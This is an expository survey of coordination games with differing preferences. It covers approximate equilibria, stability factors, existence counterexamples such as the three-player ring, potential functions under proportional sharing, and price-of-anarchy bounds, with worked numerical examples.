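# Approximate equilibria in coordination games with differing preferences

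## The game and its terms

A coordination game models a situation in which people or firms do better when they choose the same thing as others. In the games treated here, the players also have their own, differing preferences among the options. Each player gains something extra when particular other players pick the same option as she does, but that may not be the option she prefers. Researchers study which options the players end up choosing, whether they can reach a stable outcome at all, and how much better off they could have been.

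The choice of a technical standard is a typical case. Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren (2013), in *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination*, describe firms that want a shared standard although their internal costs favour different ones. A firm whose own technology is good enough may prefer to stay outside the standard. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compare standards committees, where firms negotiate before anyone commits, with markets in which one firm commits and the others follow. In the basic game, players choose separately, with no committee or leader, and the question is which combinations of choices would last once reached.

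### The model

Most of the results concern a model that Anshelevich and Sekar set out in *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (2014), the social coordination game. It has a number of players and m options, and every option is open to every player. Player i gets an *own value* $w_i^k$ from choosing option k, whatever the others do. Each pair of players i and j also has a joint gain w(i,j), never negative, which they receive only if they choose the same option. They split it in fixed shares $\gamma_{ij}$ and $\gamma_{ji}$ that add up to one. Player i's part of it is her *matching gain* from j. Writing s for the full list of choices, and $s_i$ for i's own choice, her utility is

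$$u_i(s) = w_i^{s_i} + \sum_{j:\, s_j = s_i} \gamma_{ij}\, w(i,j).$$

The formula makes several simplifying assumptions. The joint gain from matching depends on who the two players are, but not on which option they share or how many others choose it. The shares of that gain are fixed, so a player who badly wants to match cannot offer her partner a larger share. The model still covers any network of contacts, because two players who don't interact have a joint gain of zero.

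The *imbalance*, written γ, is the largest ratio between two partners' shares anywhere in the game. If every pair splits equally, γ is 1. If the most lopsided pair divides a joint gain of 3 into 2 and 1, γ is 2.

### Two firms and two standards

Suppose Firm 1 prefers standard A and Firm 2 prefers standard B. Each firm values its preferred standard at 3 and the other at 1. If both adopt the same standard, each gains a further 1.5.

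| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Utilities | Welfare | Largest factor a firm can gain by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 and 3 | 6 | none |
| A | A | 4.5 and 2.5 | 7 | 1.2 |
| B | B | 2.5 and 4.5 | 7 | 1.2 |
| B | A | 1 and 1 | 2 | 4.5 |

A player's *best response* is the option that gives the player the highest payoff, given the others' choices. If Firm 1 uses A, Firm 2 gets 2.5 from A and 3 from B, so B is its best response. In a *pure equilibrium*, every player chooses a best response and no one randomises. The only one here is the first row, where each firm uses its own favourite.

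*Welfare* is the sum of all utilities, and the *optimum* is the outcome where welfare is highest. In this game the firms reach the optimum by agreeing on either standard, which gives a welfare of 7, compared with 6 when they stay apart. The optimum does not last. If they agree on A, Firm 2 can gain 0.5 by leaving, and it has no reason to count the 1.5 that Firm 1 loses. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) traces the inefficiency of equilibria in a model of opinions to the same cause, since people who refuse to move closer to their neighbours make those neighbours worse off. The firm that gives way to reach agreement gets 2.5 instead of 3, and would need compensation that the model does not provide.

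This is where approximate equilibria come in. An outcome is an *α-approximate equilibrium* if no single player can multiply her utility by more than α by switching, and α is the *stability factor*. Setting α to 1 gives back the ordinary pure equilibrium. With both firms on A, the one that gave way can go from 2.5 to 3, a factor of 1.2, and the other can only lose by moving. So agreement is a 1.2-approximate equilibrium. Anyone willing to treat a possible improvement of 20% as too small to act on can count the optimum as stable. (Whether that is reasonable depends on what keeps the player in place, such as a payment or a cost of switching.)

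Whether the optimum is an exact equilibrium depends on the size of the gain from matching and how the firms split it. If each firm gains g from matching instead of 1.5, agreement has the higher welfare once g exceeds 1, but it is an exact equilibrium only once g reaches 2. Between those values, the firm that gives way can leave and improve its utility by a factor of 3/(1+g), which is below 1.5. Suppose instead that the joint gain stays at 3, but Firm 2 gets 2 of it and Firm 1 gets 1. With both on A, Firm 1's utility is 4 and Firm 2's is 3, so Firm 2 gains nothing by leaving and the optimum is an exact equilibrium. Welfare is still 7, since the split only moves utility between the firms. The unequal split helps here because the larger share goes to the firm that gives way. With both on B, the same split does harm, because Firm 1 gets 2 and could get 3 by leaving.

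### Poor equilibria and missing equilibria

Two standard ratios measure how much welfare the players lose in equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. With equal sharing, the two firms have only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 7/6, or about 1.17.

The ratios can be far apart in other games. Anshelevich and Sekar describe N firms choosing where to locate, each with a different favourite place. A firm gets 1 for being in its favourite place and 1 for every other firm that locates where it does. With ten firms, if all choose one firm's favourite place, that firm gets 10 and the other nine get 9 each, for a welfare of 91, and nobody wants to leave. If every firm goes to its own favourite, welfare is only 10, but nobody wants to leave then either, because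 a firm that joined another would lose 1 and gain 1. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is 9.1.

Economists call the bad outcome a coordination failure. The two firms have a different problem, because no good equilibrium exists for them. The ten firms do have one, and they would only need to be brought to it once. This is also why both ratios are in use. Chen and Roughgarden explain in *Network Design with Weighted Players* (2006) that the price of anarchy covers every stable outcome that might arise, while the price of stability suits a central authority that can propose an outcome but cannot enforce it afterwards.

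A game may also have no pure equilibrium, even with only three players, if each gains from matching the next player around a ring but not the previous one. Neither ratio has a meaning in that case. John Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists if players may randomise, but Chen and Roughgarden saw little use in that for an authority that wants to propose one outcome, because every outcome the randomising could produce might be one that some players would very much like to leave. They turned to approximate pure equilibria in a game where players share the cost of network links, and asked how much stability one has to give up to get a good outcome. The same trade-off runs through the work on social coordination games, where a larger α admits more outcomes, so the best of them is at least as good, but also requires players to pass up larger gains.

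One way to show that an equilibrium exists is to find a *potential function*, which gives each outcome a number that rises whenever a player makes a switch that benefits her. Welfare is not a potential function here, because when Firm 2 switches from A to B, it benefits but welfare drops from 7 to 6. With equal sharing, Anshelevich and Sekar use the sum of own values plus half the joint gains of the pairs that match. For the two firms, this potential is 5.5 when they agree and 6 when each chooses its favourite, so it is highest at the equilibrium rather than the optimum.

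So far, players have moved one at a time. A *strong equilibrium* is an outcome from which no group of players can move together so that every member gains. In the approximate version, no group can move together and raise every member's utility by more than the factor α. The ten scattered firms are in a pure equilibrium but not a strong one, because all ten would gain by moving to one place together.

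### Ratios and differences

One could also measure a player's incentive to switch as a difference in payoffs. An outcome is an ε-additive approximate equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching. For two firms that agree on A, ε is 0.5.

Differences depend on the unit. Multiplying every number in the example by 100 raises the possible gain to 50 but leaves the factor at 1.2. *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (2021) uses this to prove, for a class of games about the use of shared resources, that if a game has no exact equilibrium, scaling it up far enough leaves no outcome that satisfies an ε fixed in advance. The argument also applies to social coordination games, since multiplying all own values and joint gains by the same number gives another game of the same kind. People who work with additive approximation therefore rescale first. *Computing Approximate Nash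 Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2014), on games in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, divides a player's payoffs by her number of neighbours. Otherwise, a player with many neighbours could have much higher regret than the others.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) goes further by letting each player's utility have its own arbitrary unit. The size of a gain then has no meaning, and only ratios can be compared. This is a good argument for the stability factor, but it does not justify measuring welfare as a plain sum, which needs one unit for all players. The paper therefore multiplies the players' utilities, where Anshelevich and Sekar add them.

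A weakness of ratios is that they depend on where zero utility is set. Adding 10 to each firm's own value for both standards does not change any firm's incentives, and the firm that gave way can still gain exactly 0.5 by leaving, but its factor falls from 1.2 to 1.04. In the social coordination game, a utility of zero means that a player gets nothing from her option and nothing from any partner. In applications where that is not a natural baseline, a stability factor of 1.2 or 2 is not very informative.

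### Where the model comes from

The oldest related game is the Battle of the Sexes, which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced in 1957. A couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In the classic version, the players benefit only if they choose the same event, so going to either event together is an equilibrium, as either shared choice is for the two firms once g exceeds 2. Anshelevich and Sekar let a player keep her own value when she is alone, which makes staying apart a serious possibility.

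Party affiliation games added the network. In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004), people choose between two parties and want to be with their friends and away from their enemies. A player's payoff is +1 or −1, depending on which side the weights of her relationships favour. Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna noted in *Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfiability Games* (2010) that approximation is pointless with these payoffs, because every approximate equilibrium is exact. They instead used the total weight of a player's friends on her side and enemies on the other as her payoff. If there are only friends, this is a two-option social coordination game with equal sharing and no own values. In the general social coordination game, nobody has enemies, and the conflict comes from the own values.

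The tension between keeping a private view and agreeing with others comes from opinion games. In *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* an opinion is a number, and a person is penalized for the squared distance of her expressed opinion from her internal view and from her neighbours' expressed opinions. She can always compromise by averaging, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (2025) applies both penalties to opinions with several dimensions. But two technical standards usually have no average, so Chierichetti and colleagues adapted the game to a fixed list of options.

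The last source is the theory of coalitions, in particular hedonic games, where a player cares only about who else is in her group. Research on these games continues, for example in *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio, 2026). Anshelevich and Sekar show how to translate their own game into a hedonic game. They add one immovable player for each option and treat a player's own value for an option as her gain from joining the immovable player there.

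### Variants that recur

Some results from related models seem to apply directly to the social coordination game but do not, because the models differ in how partners share, which options are available, and whether players receive utility or incur costs.

Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, keep own values but give both partners the same payoff. They also allow *restricted options*, where some players may choose only some of the options. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination Games on Graphs*, also restrict options but drop own values, and each player's payoff is the number of neighbours who chose the same option as she did. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, bring back own values as "bonuses" and allow a match to benefit only one of the two partners.

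Giving every permitted option an enormous own value in the main model preserves the exact equilibria of the game with restricted options. However, these values dominate the utilities and push every ratio between equilibria towards 1, so a bound on stability factors or on the price of anarchy does not carry over.

Measuring costs instead of utilities causes a similar problem. Chierichetti and colleagues assign players one cost for departing from their favourite option and another for differing from their neighbours. The two firms fit this model if each has a cost of 2 for using the standard it likes less and 1.5 for using a different standard from the other firm. Each firm's utility is then 4.5 minus its cost, so the incentives are unchanged. Staying apart costs the two firms 3 in total and agreeing costs them 2, so the price of anarchy, now the equilibrium's cost divided by the lowest possible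 cost, is 1.5 instead of 1.17. When the firms agree, the one using the standard it likes less can cut its cost from 2 to 1.5 by switching, so the stability factor is 1.33 instead of 1.2.

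## Counterexamples and existence proofs for pure equilibria

A social coordination game with three players and three options can lack a pure equilibrium. In Anshelevich and Sekar's example, the players form a ring. Player 1 values option 1 at √2 (about 1.41) and option 2 at 1. Player 2 values option 2 at √2 and option 3 at 1, and player 3 values option 3 at √2 and option 1 at 1. Each player values her remaining option at 0. Player 1 also gains 1 if she matches player 2, as does player 2 if she matches player 3, and player 3 if she matches player 1. The other player in each match gains nothing from it.

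### Why the three players never settle

If player 2 chooses her favourite, option 2, player 1 gets 2 by joining her and only √2 from option 1. If player 2 chooses anything else, player 1 gets at least √2 from option 1 and at most 1 from option 2 or 3. Player 1's best response is therefore her own favourite exactly when player 2 does not choose hers. The payoffs are the same for the other two players, so the same rule relates each of them to the next player in the ring.

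In a pure equilibrium, players who choose their favourite strategy would have to alternate around the ring with players who don't. This is impossible with three players, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

The same observation gives the stability factor. In every outcome, some player and the next one either both choose their favourites or both don't. If both do, the player whose utility depends on the other has √2 and could get 2 by switching. If neither does, she has at most 1 and could get at least √2. In both cases, switching multiplies her utility by at least √2. When all three players choose their favourites, none can gain more than this factor, so √2 is the best stability factor this game allows.

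If the players start on their favourites and player 1 joins player 2, they enter a loop of six outcomes:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Next move | Mover's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Player 2 joins player 3 on option 3 | 1.41 to 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Player 1 goes back to option 1 | 1 to 1.41 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Player 3 joins player 1 on option 1 | 1.41 to 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Player 2 goes back to option 2 | 1 to 1.41 |
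| 1 | 2 | 1 | Player 1 joins player 2 on option 2 | 1.41 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Player 3 goes back to option 3 | 1 to 1.41 |

The last move leads back to the first row. Each time a player moves to join someone, she leaves behind the player who had joined her. This doesn't lower her payoff, because she gained nothing from being with that player.

Anshelevich and Sekar prove that every three-option game has a √2-approximate equilibrium, so none is worse than this one. For four or more options, they prove that a 1.618-approximate equilibrium always exists. The three players would have an equilibrium only if they could randomise. A larger game also has no pure equilibrium if it contains such a ring and the three members gain nothing from players outside it, because at least one member can always gain by switching, whatever the others do.

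### Variations on the ring

The odd number of players matters. With four players and four options arranged in the same way, players 1 and 3 can stay on their favourites while player 2 joins player 3 and player 4 joins player 1, and then nobody wants to move. Rings of five, seven or any larger odd number of players, like the ring of three, have no pure equilibrium.

One-way gains make the imbalance in this game infinite, but a much milder imbalance also rules out an equilibrium (this is a calculation made here, not a published result). Suppose we raise the value of each favourite to 1.5 and give a player a return gain of 0.4 when the player before her in the ring matches her. If player 2 is on option 2, player 1 gets at least 2 by joining her and at most 1.9 on option 1, even if player 3 is there too. If player 2 is elsewhere, player 1 gets at least 1.5 on option 1 and at most 1.4 on the others.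 Each player still wants her favourite exactly when the next player is not on that player's own favourite, so there is still no equilibrium. The imbalance is now 2.5, and any return gain below 0.5 also works, so an imbalance just above 2 is enough for this ring.

Restricting the options in the ring lets players gain much more by switching. Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs*, give three players two options each. A player's favourite is worth 1 to her, her other option is worth 0, and matching is worth 2. They check all eight outcomes and find a player who wants to switch in each. When all three play their favourites, any of them can double her utility by switching, and in every other outcome at least one player can improve hers by at least that factor.

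In the next example, also calculated for this report, some player can always double her utility. Player 1 can choose only option 1 or 2, player 2 only option 2 or 3, and player 3 only option 3 or 1, where the first option listed is each player's favourite. A player gets 2 for her favourite or 1 for her other option, plus 3 if she matches the next player, with player 1 following player 3. Players 1 and 2 have only option 2 in common. If player 2 chooses it, player 1 can go from 2 to 4 by switching to it from her favourite. If player 2 does not, player 1 can go from 1 to 2 by switching from it back to her favourite. The same holds for the other players by symmetry. Since there are three players in the cycle, some player and the next must be both on or both off their favourites, and the first of these two can double her utility.

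More generally, suppose that matching is worth g, the favourite is worth √(1+g), and the other option is still worth 1. A player who gains by matching the next player can raise their payoff from √(1+g) to 1+g, and one who gains by returning to their favourite can raise it from 1 to √(1+g). Both payoffs increase by a factor of √(1+g), which is 2 when g is 3, 10 when g is 99, and grows without bound as g increases. So when options are restricted, there is no α for which every game has an α-approximate equilibrium.

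This problem disappears when every player can choose any option. If all three players choose option 1, again with g = 3, player 1 gets 5, player 2 gets 3 and player 3 gets 4. Player 2 gets no value from option 1 itself, but matching player 3 there is worth 3 to her, and her favourite would give her only 2. No player gains by switching, so this is an exact equilibrium. In the main model, a player can always switch to a valuable partner's option, and a guarantee such as 1.618 depends on that.

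High own values can again replace the restriction. If the two better options are worth 4 and 3 instead of 2 and 1, with matching still worth 3, the equilibrium on option 1 disappears, because player 2 would rather have 4 on her own. But the factor by which some player can always improve is now only 4/3.

Anshelevich and Sekar also give an example in which the factor is unbounded, and in theirs every player can choose any option. They let a player's utility depend in any way on her option and on the whole group that shares it. For any c ≥ 1, player 1 gets c² alone on option 1, c alone on option 2, and c³ on either if player 2 is there too. On option 3 she gets nothing alone and only c with both of the others. The other two players have the same utilities, shifted cyclically. If player 2 is on option 2, her favourite, player 1 can go from c² to c³ by joining her. Otherwise, player 1 gets at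 most c on options 2 and 3 but could get at least c² on option 1. So some player can always multiply her utility by at least c.

Dividing all these numbers by c gives c for the favourite, 1 for the second option alone and c² for the second option with the partner. These are the values in the ring with restricted options when g is c² − 1. Anshelevich and Sekar present the example as one about complementarities, where a group is worth more than its members would be separately. But the ring does not depend on effects of group size. Its factor is unbounded because player 1 values player 2's company highly on option 2 and hardly at all on option 3. In the main model, player 1 would value that company equally on both.

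### Two options

A pure equilibrium always exists when there are only two options, however unequal the sharing. Anshelevich and Sekar find one with a two-pass procedure that can start from any outcome.

In the first pass, players may move only from option 1 to option 2. They move one at a time, whenever the move benefits the player making it, until nobody left on option 1 wants to switch. In the second pass, players may move only from option 2 to option 1, under the same rule. Each player can move at most once in each pass, so n players make at most 2n moves.

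When the second pass ends, nobody on option 2 wants to leave, since otherwise the pass would have continued. Nobody on option 1 wants to leave either. Some of these players were already there when the first pass ended, and they did not want to move then. Since then, players have only moved from option 2 to option 1, so staying is at least as attractive as it was. The others joined during the second pass. Each preferred option 1 when she moved, and everyone who moved after her also went to option 1, so she still prefers it.

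Apt and colleagues give this proof in full in their paper on weighted directed graphs, and point out that the only fact about utilities it uses is that a player never loses when somebody joins her option. The proof therefore works regardless of how partners split their gains, whether utilities add up over pairs, or whether some players have only one option.

The argument fails with three options. In the fifth row of the table, player 1 wants to leave option 1 because player 2 has just moved from option 3 to option 2, even though that move did not involve option 1. This cannot happen with two options, because every move in the second pass makes option 1 better and option 2 worse for everyone it affects.

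Even with two options, the order of moves can determine whether players reach an equilibrium. Suppose three players in a one-way ring have no values of their own for the options, and each gains 1 from matching the next player. Player 1 is on option A and the other two are on B. Player 3 switches to A to match player 1, and then player 1 switches to B to match player 2. Now player 3 is alone on A, and the same two steps can repeat forever with the players' roles shifted. If all three were on the same option, none would want to switch. The two-pass procedure would reach such an equilibrium, but players who move in an unlucky order may never do so.

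The two-option result also holds when each player has her own payoffs. In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) give each player a separate two-by-two payoff table, which she uses with all her neighbours. A player is a coordinator if an option becomes more attractive to her as more neighbours choose it, and an anti-coordinator if it becomes less attractive. A coordinator may still need a large majority of her neighbours on an option before she switches to it. A network with no anti-coordinators always has a pure equilibrium.

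The proof fails when some players want to differ. The smallest counterexample is matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather switch. In the terms of the social coordination game, the player who wants to differ has a negative matching gain, so somebody joining her option does hurt her.

A single player who opposes the majority can destroy the equilibrium of a larger network, depending on the links among the other players. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five players who follow the majority of their neighbours and one who opposes it. The most connected version of the network has an equilibrium in which the five agree and the sixth takes the other option. Removing a link between two of the five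 leaves an equilibrium, but now one of them sides with the sixth player. Removing one more link leaves no equilibrium.

Arditti and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out. A pure equilibrium exists if every player who wants to match has at least half of her links, by weight, to others who want to match. When all of these players choose the same option, none of them gains by switching, whatever the players who want to differ do. The remaining players then face a game among themselves that always has a pure equilibrium. The condition is not necessary, as the network with one missing link shows.

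### One weight per player

With three or more options, a restriction on how partners share their gains can guarantee an equilibrium. Anshelevich and Sekar give each player i a single positive weight, written here as $\lambda_i$. When two players match, they split their joint gain in proportion to their weights:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}, \qquad \gamma_{ji} = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

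They call this the correlated coordination condition. Equal sharing is the case where all weights are the same. A player with weight 4 gets four fifths of her joint gain with a player of weight 1, and two thirds with a player of weight 2.

A game of this kind has a potential function:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_i \frac{w_i^{s_i}}{\lambda_i} + \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j \text{ that match}} \frac{w(i,j)}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

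To see that it rises with every beneficial switch, let player i move from option k to option l while everyone else stays put. Her utility changes by

$$\Delta u_i = w_i^{l} - w_i^{k} + \sum_{j \text{ on } l} \frac{\lambda_i\, w(i,j)}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} - \sum_{j \text{ on } k} \frac{\lambda_i\, w(i,j)}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

Taking out the factor $\lambda_i$ gives

$$\Delta u_i = \lambda_i \left[ \frac{w_i^{l} - w_i^{k}}{\lambda_i} + \sum_{j \text{ on } l} \frac{w(i,j)}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} - \sum_{j \text{ on } k} \frac{w(i,j)}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} \right].$$

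The expression in brackets is the change in Φ, because the only terms of Φ that change are player i's own value and her matches. So $\Delta u_i = \lambda_i \Delta\Phi$, and since $\lambda_i$ is positive, her utility rises exactly when Φ does. Φ can't keep rising forever because the game has finitely many outcomes, so the players must eventually reach one where nobody can benefit from a switch. Unlike the two-pass procedure, this works whatever order the players move in.

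The ring of three illustrates the effect of the condition. The own values are still √2, 1 and 0, and each pair still has a joint gain of 1, but the two partners now take half each. If all three players begin on their favourites, player 1 still wants to join player 2, because 1.5 is more than √2. This time player 2 also gains 0.5 when player 1 joins her. She now has about 1.91 on option 2 and would get only 1.5 by joining player 3, so she stays. Player 3 has √2 and could get at most 1 elsewhere. The game therefore stops after one move, with Φ having risen from about 4.24 to about 4.33.

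A game with a high imbalance can still have an equilibrium. If all its pairs split by weight, it has one even when two partners have weights of 1000 and 1, which is an imbalance of 1000. The ring with a return gain of 0.4 has an imbalance of only 2.5 but no equilibrium. Each player in that ring gets 2.5 times as much from matching the next player as the next player gets from matching her. These pairs cannot all split by weight, because that would require player 1's weight to be 2.5 times player 2's, player 2's to be 2.5 times player 3's, and player 3's to be 2.5 times player 1's, which is impossible.

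This suggests a way to check the condition without knowing the weights. Around every closed loop of partners, the ratios in which each pair splits its joint gain must multiply to 1. If they do, one can set any player's weight to 1 and work out everybody else's from the ratios, and different routes to the same player will give the same weight. A game whose partners form no closed loops therefore always has an equilibrium, as long as both members of each pair get something. Two-player games are a special case, so a counterexample with non-negative gains needs at least three players. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2021) uses a related condition on loops, "transitive relative importance", in games where each player's choice is a number. There, too, rescaling the players' weights gives a potential, and no directed network game that violates the condition has a potential of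 the quadratic form the paper considers.

Anshelevich and Sekar also describe the condition in a form that makes it easier to judge whether real partners would split their gains this way. Each player has one number for how much she benefits from others and another for how much others benefit from her. Player i's gain from matching player j is the product of i's first number, j's second number and a value that depends on the pair but is the same for both. This seems a reasonable approximation if some people are more influential than others, but it fails if influence is cyclic, for example if firm A is the dominant partner of B, B of C, and C of A.

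The proof does not use the main model's assumption that every option is open, so it also holds when options are restricted. An equilibrium therefore always exists in Rahn and Schäfer's games, where partners receive the same payoff but may have different options. Anshelevich and Sekar extend the proof from pairs to larger groups, whose members gain only if they all choose the same option, provided that they split each gain in proportion to their weights. The gain can also depend on which option they share. So the features that made the ring's stability factor unbounded do not rule out an equilibrium by themselves, but they do in combination with gains that each player gets only from the next player.

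The gains may be negative, if they are negative for both partners. Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, study conformists, who want to match as many neighbours as possible, and rebels, who want to match as few as possible. Other players never change their option, which in effect gives their neighbours own values. A network of these fixed players with only conformists or only rebels has a potential function for any number of options. But when a conformist and a rebel are neighbours, a match is worth +1 to the conformist and −1 to the rebel, and no positive weights can produce gains of opposite sign.

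A neighbouring conformist and rebel can be enough to leave a network of any size without an equilibrium. Pei and colleagues suppose that all the pair's other neighbours are fixed players spread evenly over the options. The effects of these fixed players cancel out, so the pair is left playing matching pennies. This pattern might occur in many places in a large random network where players' types are independent and each player has few neighbours on average. Pei and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the numbers of neighbours, the probability of an equilibrium tends to zero as the network grows. Cao and colleagues have a similar result for two options.

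That result depends on rebels being present and scattered at random, so it does not show that equilibria are rare in coordination games. On a line or a ring with at least three options, Pei and colleagues find that an equilibrium exists exactly when every conformist has at least one neighbour who is a conformist or a fixed player. This condition is not demanding if conformists are mostly linked to each other.

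### One-way gains on special networks

If gains run one way and there are more than two options, neither the two-pass argument nor the potential function applies, and whether an equilibrium must exist depends on the shape of the network. The simplest case is a network with no directed cycles. The players can then be numbered so that each gains only from players with lower numbers. If they choose in that order, nobody has a reason to change her choice later, because the players who choose after her cannot affect her. Apt and colleagues show that this procedure reaches an equilibrium in at most n − 1 moves from any starting outcome, whatever the players' own values, the sizes of the gains and the restrictions on options.

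Deleting one link turns the ring of three into such a network. If player 3 no longer gains from matching player 1, she stays on option 3. Player 2 also chooses option 3, and player 1 stays on option 1.

Closed rings are harder. For a single one-way ring in which players may have restricted options, Apt and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if at most two players have own values or at most two links carry a matching gain other than 1. Both results also require all own values to be whole numbers. In the proofs, the players choose in turn round the ring, and this process ends after at most 3n moves under the condition on own values and at most 4n − 1 under the condition on gains.

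A player without own values can only copy the player she gains from or, if she can't, keep her current option. So if only two players have own values, new options can enter the ring at only two points. Each of these two players either copies the player she gains from or switches to the option she values most for its own sake. Apt and colleagues list the possible sequences of such switches and find that all are short. One reason is that three switches in a row to a player's most valued option cannot occur, because the third would give the same payoff as the first and so would not be an improvement.

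When all gains are 1, the proof depends on the values being whole numbers. A player's highest value is then at least 1 above any lower one. Matching adds only 1, so it can never make a lower-valued option strictly better. Each player can therefore consider only the options she values most and use matching to choose among them. Once every player has chosen one of these, a player can improve only by copying the player she gains from matching, and a copied option travels at most once round the ring.

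The original ring of three does not contradict this result, even though its gains are exactly 1 on every link. The values √2 and 1 differ by only 0.41, which is less than the gain from matching. Multiplying everything by 100 and rounding would give whole numbers, but it would also raise the gains to 100 and break the condition on gains. The important assumption is that matching is never worth more than the gap between a player's best and next-best own values, which is hard to see when it is stated as a condition on whole numbers and unit gains.

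Simon and Wojtczak's ring, with gains of 2 and favourites worth 1, shows that the two conditions cannot be relaxed much. It has three players with own values and three links with gains above 1, and it has no pure equilibrium. If either number were two, a pure equilibrium would exist.

Own values and unequal gains are not essential to such a failure either, if options are restricted. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs*, build a nine-player game in which nobody has own values and every gain is 1. Three of the players have only one option each, and they stand in for the own values. Three others have a single neighbour whom they always do well to copy, which lets the influence of one player reach another by two routes and count double. The remaining three are then in the same position as the players in Simon and Wojtczak's ring. (If every option were open,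 a game without own values would have an obvious equilibrium, with everyone on the same option.)

There are positive results for networks with several rings, again with restricted options. If all gains are 1 and no two rings share a player, one can settle the rings one after another. When the players in a ring choose, the outside choices that affect them are already fixed and act as whole-number own values. Rings may also form a chain in which each shares one player with the next. This case is harder because settling one ring may unsettle the ring before it, so the procedure has to go back and forth. For a chain of m rings with v players each, Apt and colleagues show that it still ends within 3vm³ moves.

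Simon and Wojtczak close the chain so that the last ring also meets the first. A pure equilibrium still exists if all gains are 1, but there can be none with just three rings of three players and one gain of 2 in each ring. Adding links across a single ring can also leave the game without a pure equilibrium, even if all gains are 1. There does not seem to be a simple description of the networks that guarantee a pure equilibrium. We should not expect one that is easy to check, since deciding whether a given game of this kind has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

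The existence of an equilibrium also does not mean that players can reach it. Apt and colleagues construct a game with twelve players who all have the same three options and no own values. It has three obvious equilibria, in each of which everyone chooses the same option. From one starting outcome, however, nine of the players are so well matched with each other that they never want to move. Their choices give the other three players the same incentives as own values would. Those three are linked in a one-way ring and keep switching options forever. No sequence of beneficial moves leads from there to any of the equilibria, even if players may move in groups.

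## Worst-case bounds on welfare at equilibrium

In a social coordination game with m options, any pure equilibrium that exists has at least 1/m of the optimal welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most m. Anshelevich and Sekar prove this for any values players place on the options, any joint gains from coordinating, and any way of splitting those gains.

### Why the worst equilibrium is at most m times worse

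Take an equilibrium s, and suppose player i gives up her option and picks one of the m options at random, each with probability 1/m, while everyone else stays put. Her expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(w_i^k+\sum_{j:\,s_j=k}\gamma_{ij}\,w(i,j)\Big)=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_i^k+\sum_{j\neq i}\gamma_{ij}\,w(i,j)\Big).$$

The two sides are equal because every other player is on exactly one option, so a random choice matches each of them with probability 1/m. The bracket on the right adds player i's own values for all the options to her matching gains from all the other players. No outcome can give her more than this total, so her expected utility from a random choice is at least 1/m of her utility in the optimum. Since s is an equilibrium, no option would give her more than her utility in s, so the average over options can't exceed it either. Her utility in s is therefore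 at least 1/m of her utility in the optimum, and summing over all players gives the bound.

In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can get more than α times her current payoff by switching options, so by the same argument welfare is at least 1/(αm) of the optimum.

The argument also covers players who randomise, because the random deviation does not depend on what the others are doing. In a mixed equilibrium, each player randomises independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, one random draw sets everybody's options, which may be correlated, and no player can raise her expected utility by committing to a fixed option before the draw. The inequality holds for every outcome the draw might produce, so it also holds on average, and expected welfare is at least 1/m of the optimum. This is useful for games like the ring of three, which has a mixed equilibrium but no pure one.

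The bound cannot be improved, even with equal sharing and no own values. *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2020) uses a construction that, with three options, has six players in three couples. Partners gain 1 each from matching, and players from different couples gain 0.5 each. If each couple chooses a different option, every player gets 1. Nobody gains by switching to another couple's option, since a player who did so would get 0.5 from each member of that couple, which is also 1. If all six chose the same option, each would get 3. Total welfare would then be 18 instead of 6, a ratio of 3.

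### Networks with few links

A bound of m is weak when there are very many options, such as possible locations for a firm. Kleer and Schäfer prove that the price of anarchy is at most 1 + (1+γ)ρ, which does not depend on m. Here γ is the imbalance, and ρ is the density of the network in which two players are linked if they have a joint gain. This density is the largest ratio of links to players in any part of the network.

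The proof starts from two linked players i and j in an equilibrium s. Either could join the other, so each must already have at least her share of their joint gain. The smaller share is at least 1/(1+γ) of the whole, so w(i,j) is at most (1+γ) times the utility of whichever player has less. Each player also has at least her own value for the option she would choose in the optimum s\*, since she could switch to it. Together these give

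$$u(s^*)\;\le\;\sum_i u_i(s)+(1+\gamma)\sum_{\text{links } i,j}\min\{u_i(s),u_j(s)\}.$$

It remains to show that the last sum is at most ρ times total utility. Kleer and Schäfer use linear programming for this, but a counting argument also works. For any level t, the players whose utility is above t have at most ρ links among them per player, by the definition of density. A link contributes to the sum at level t only if both its ends are above t, so adding up over all levels gives the result.

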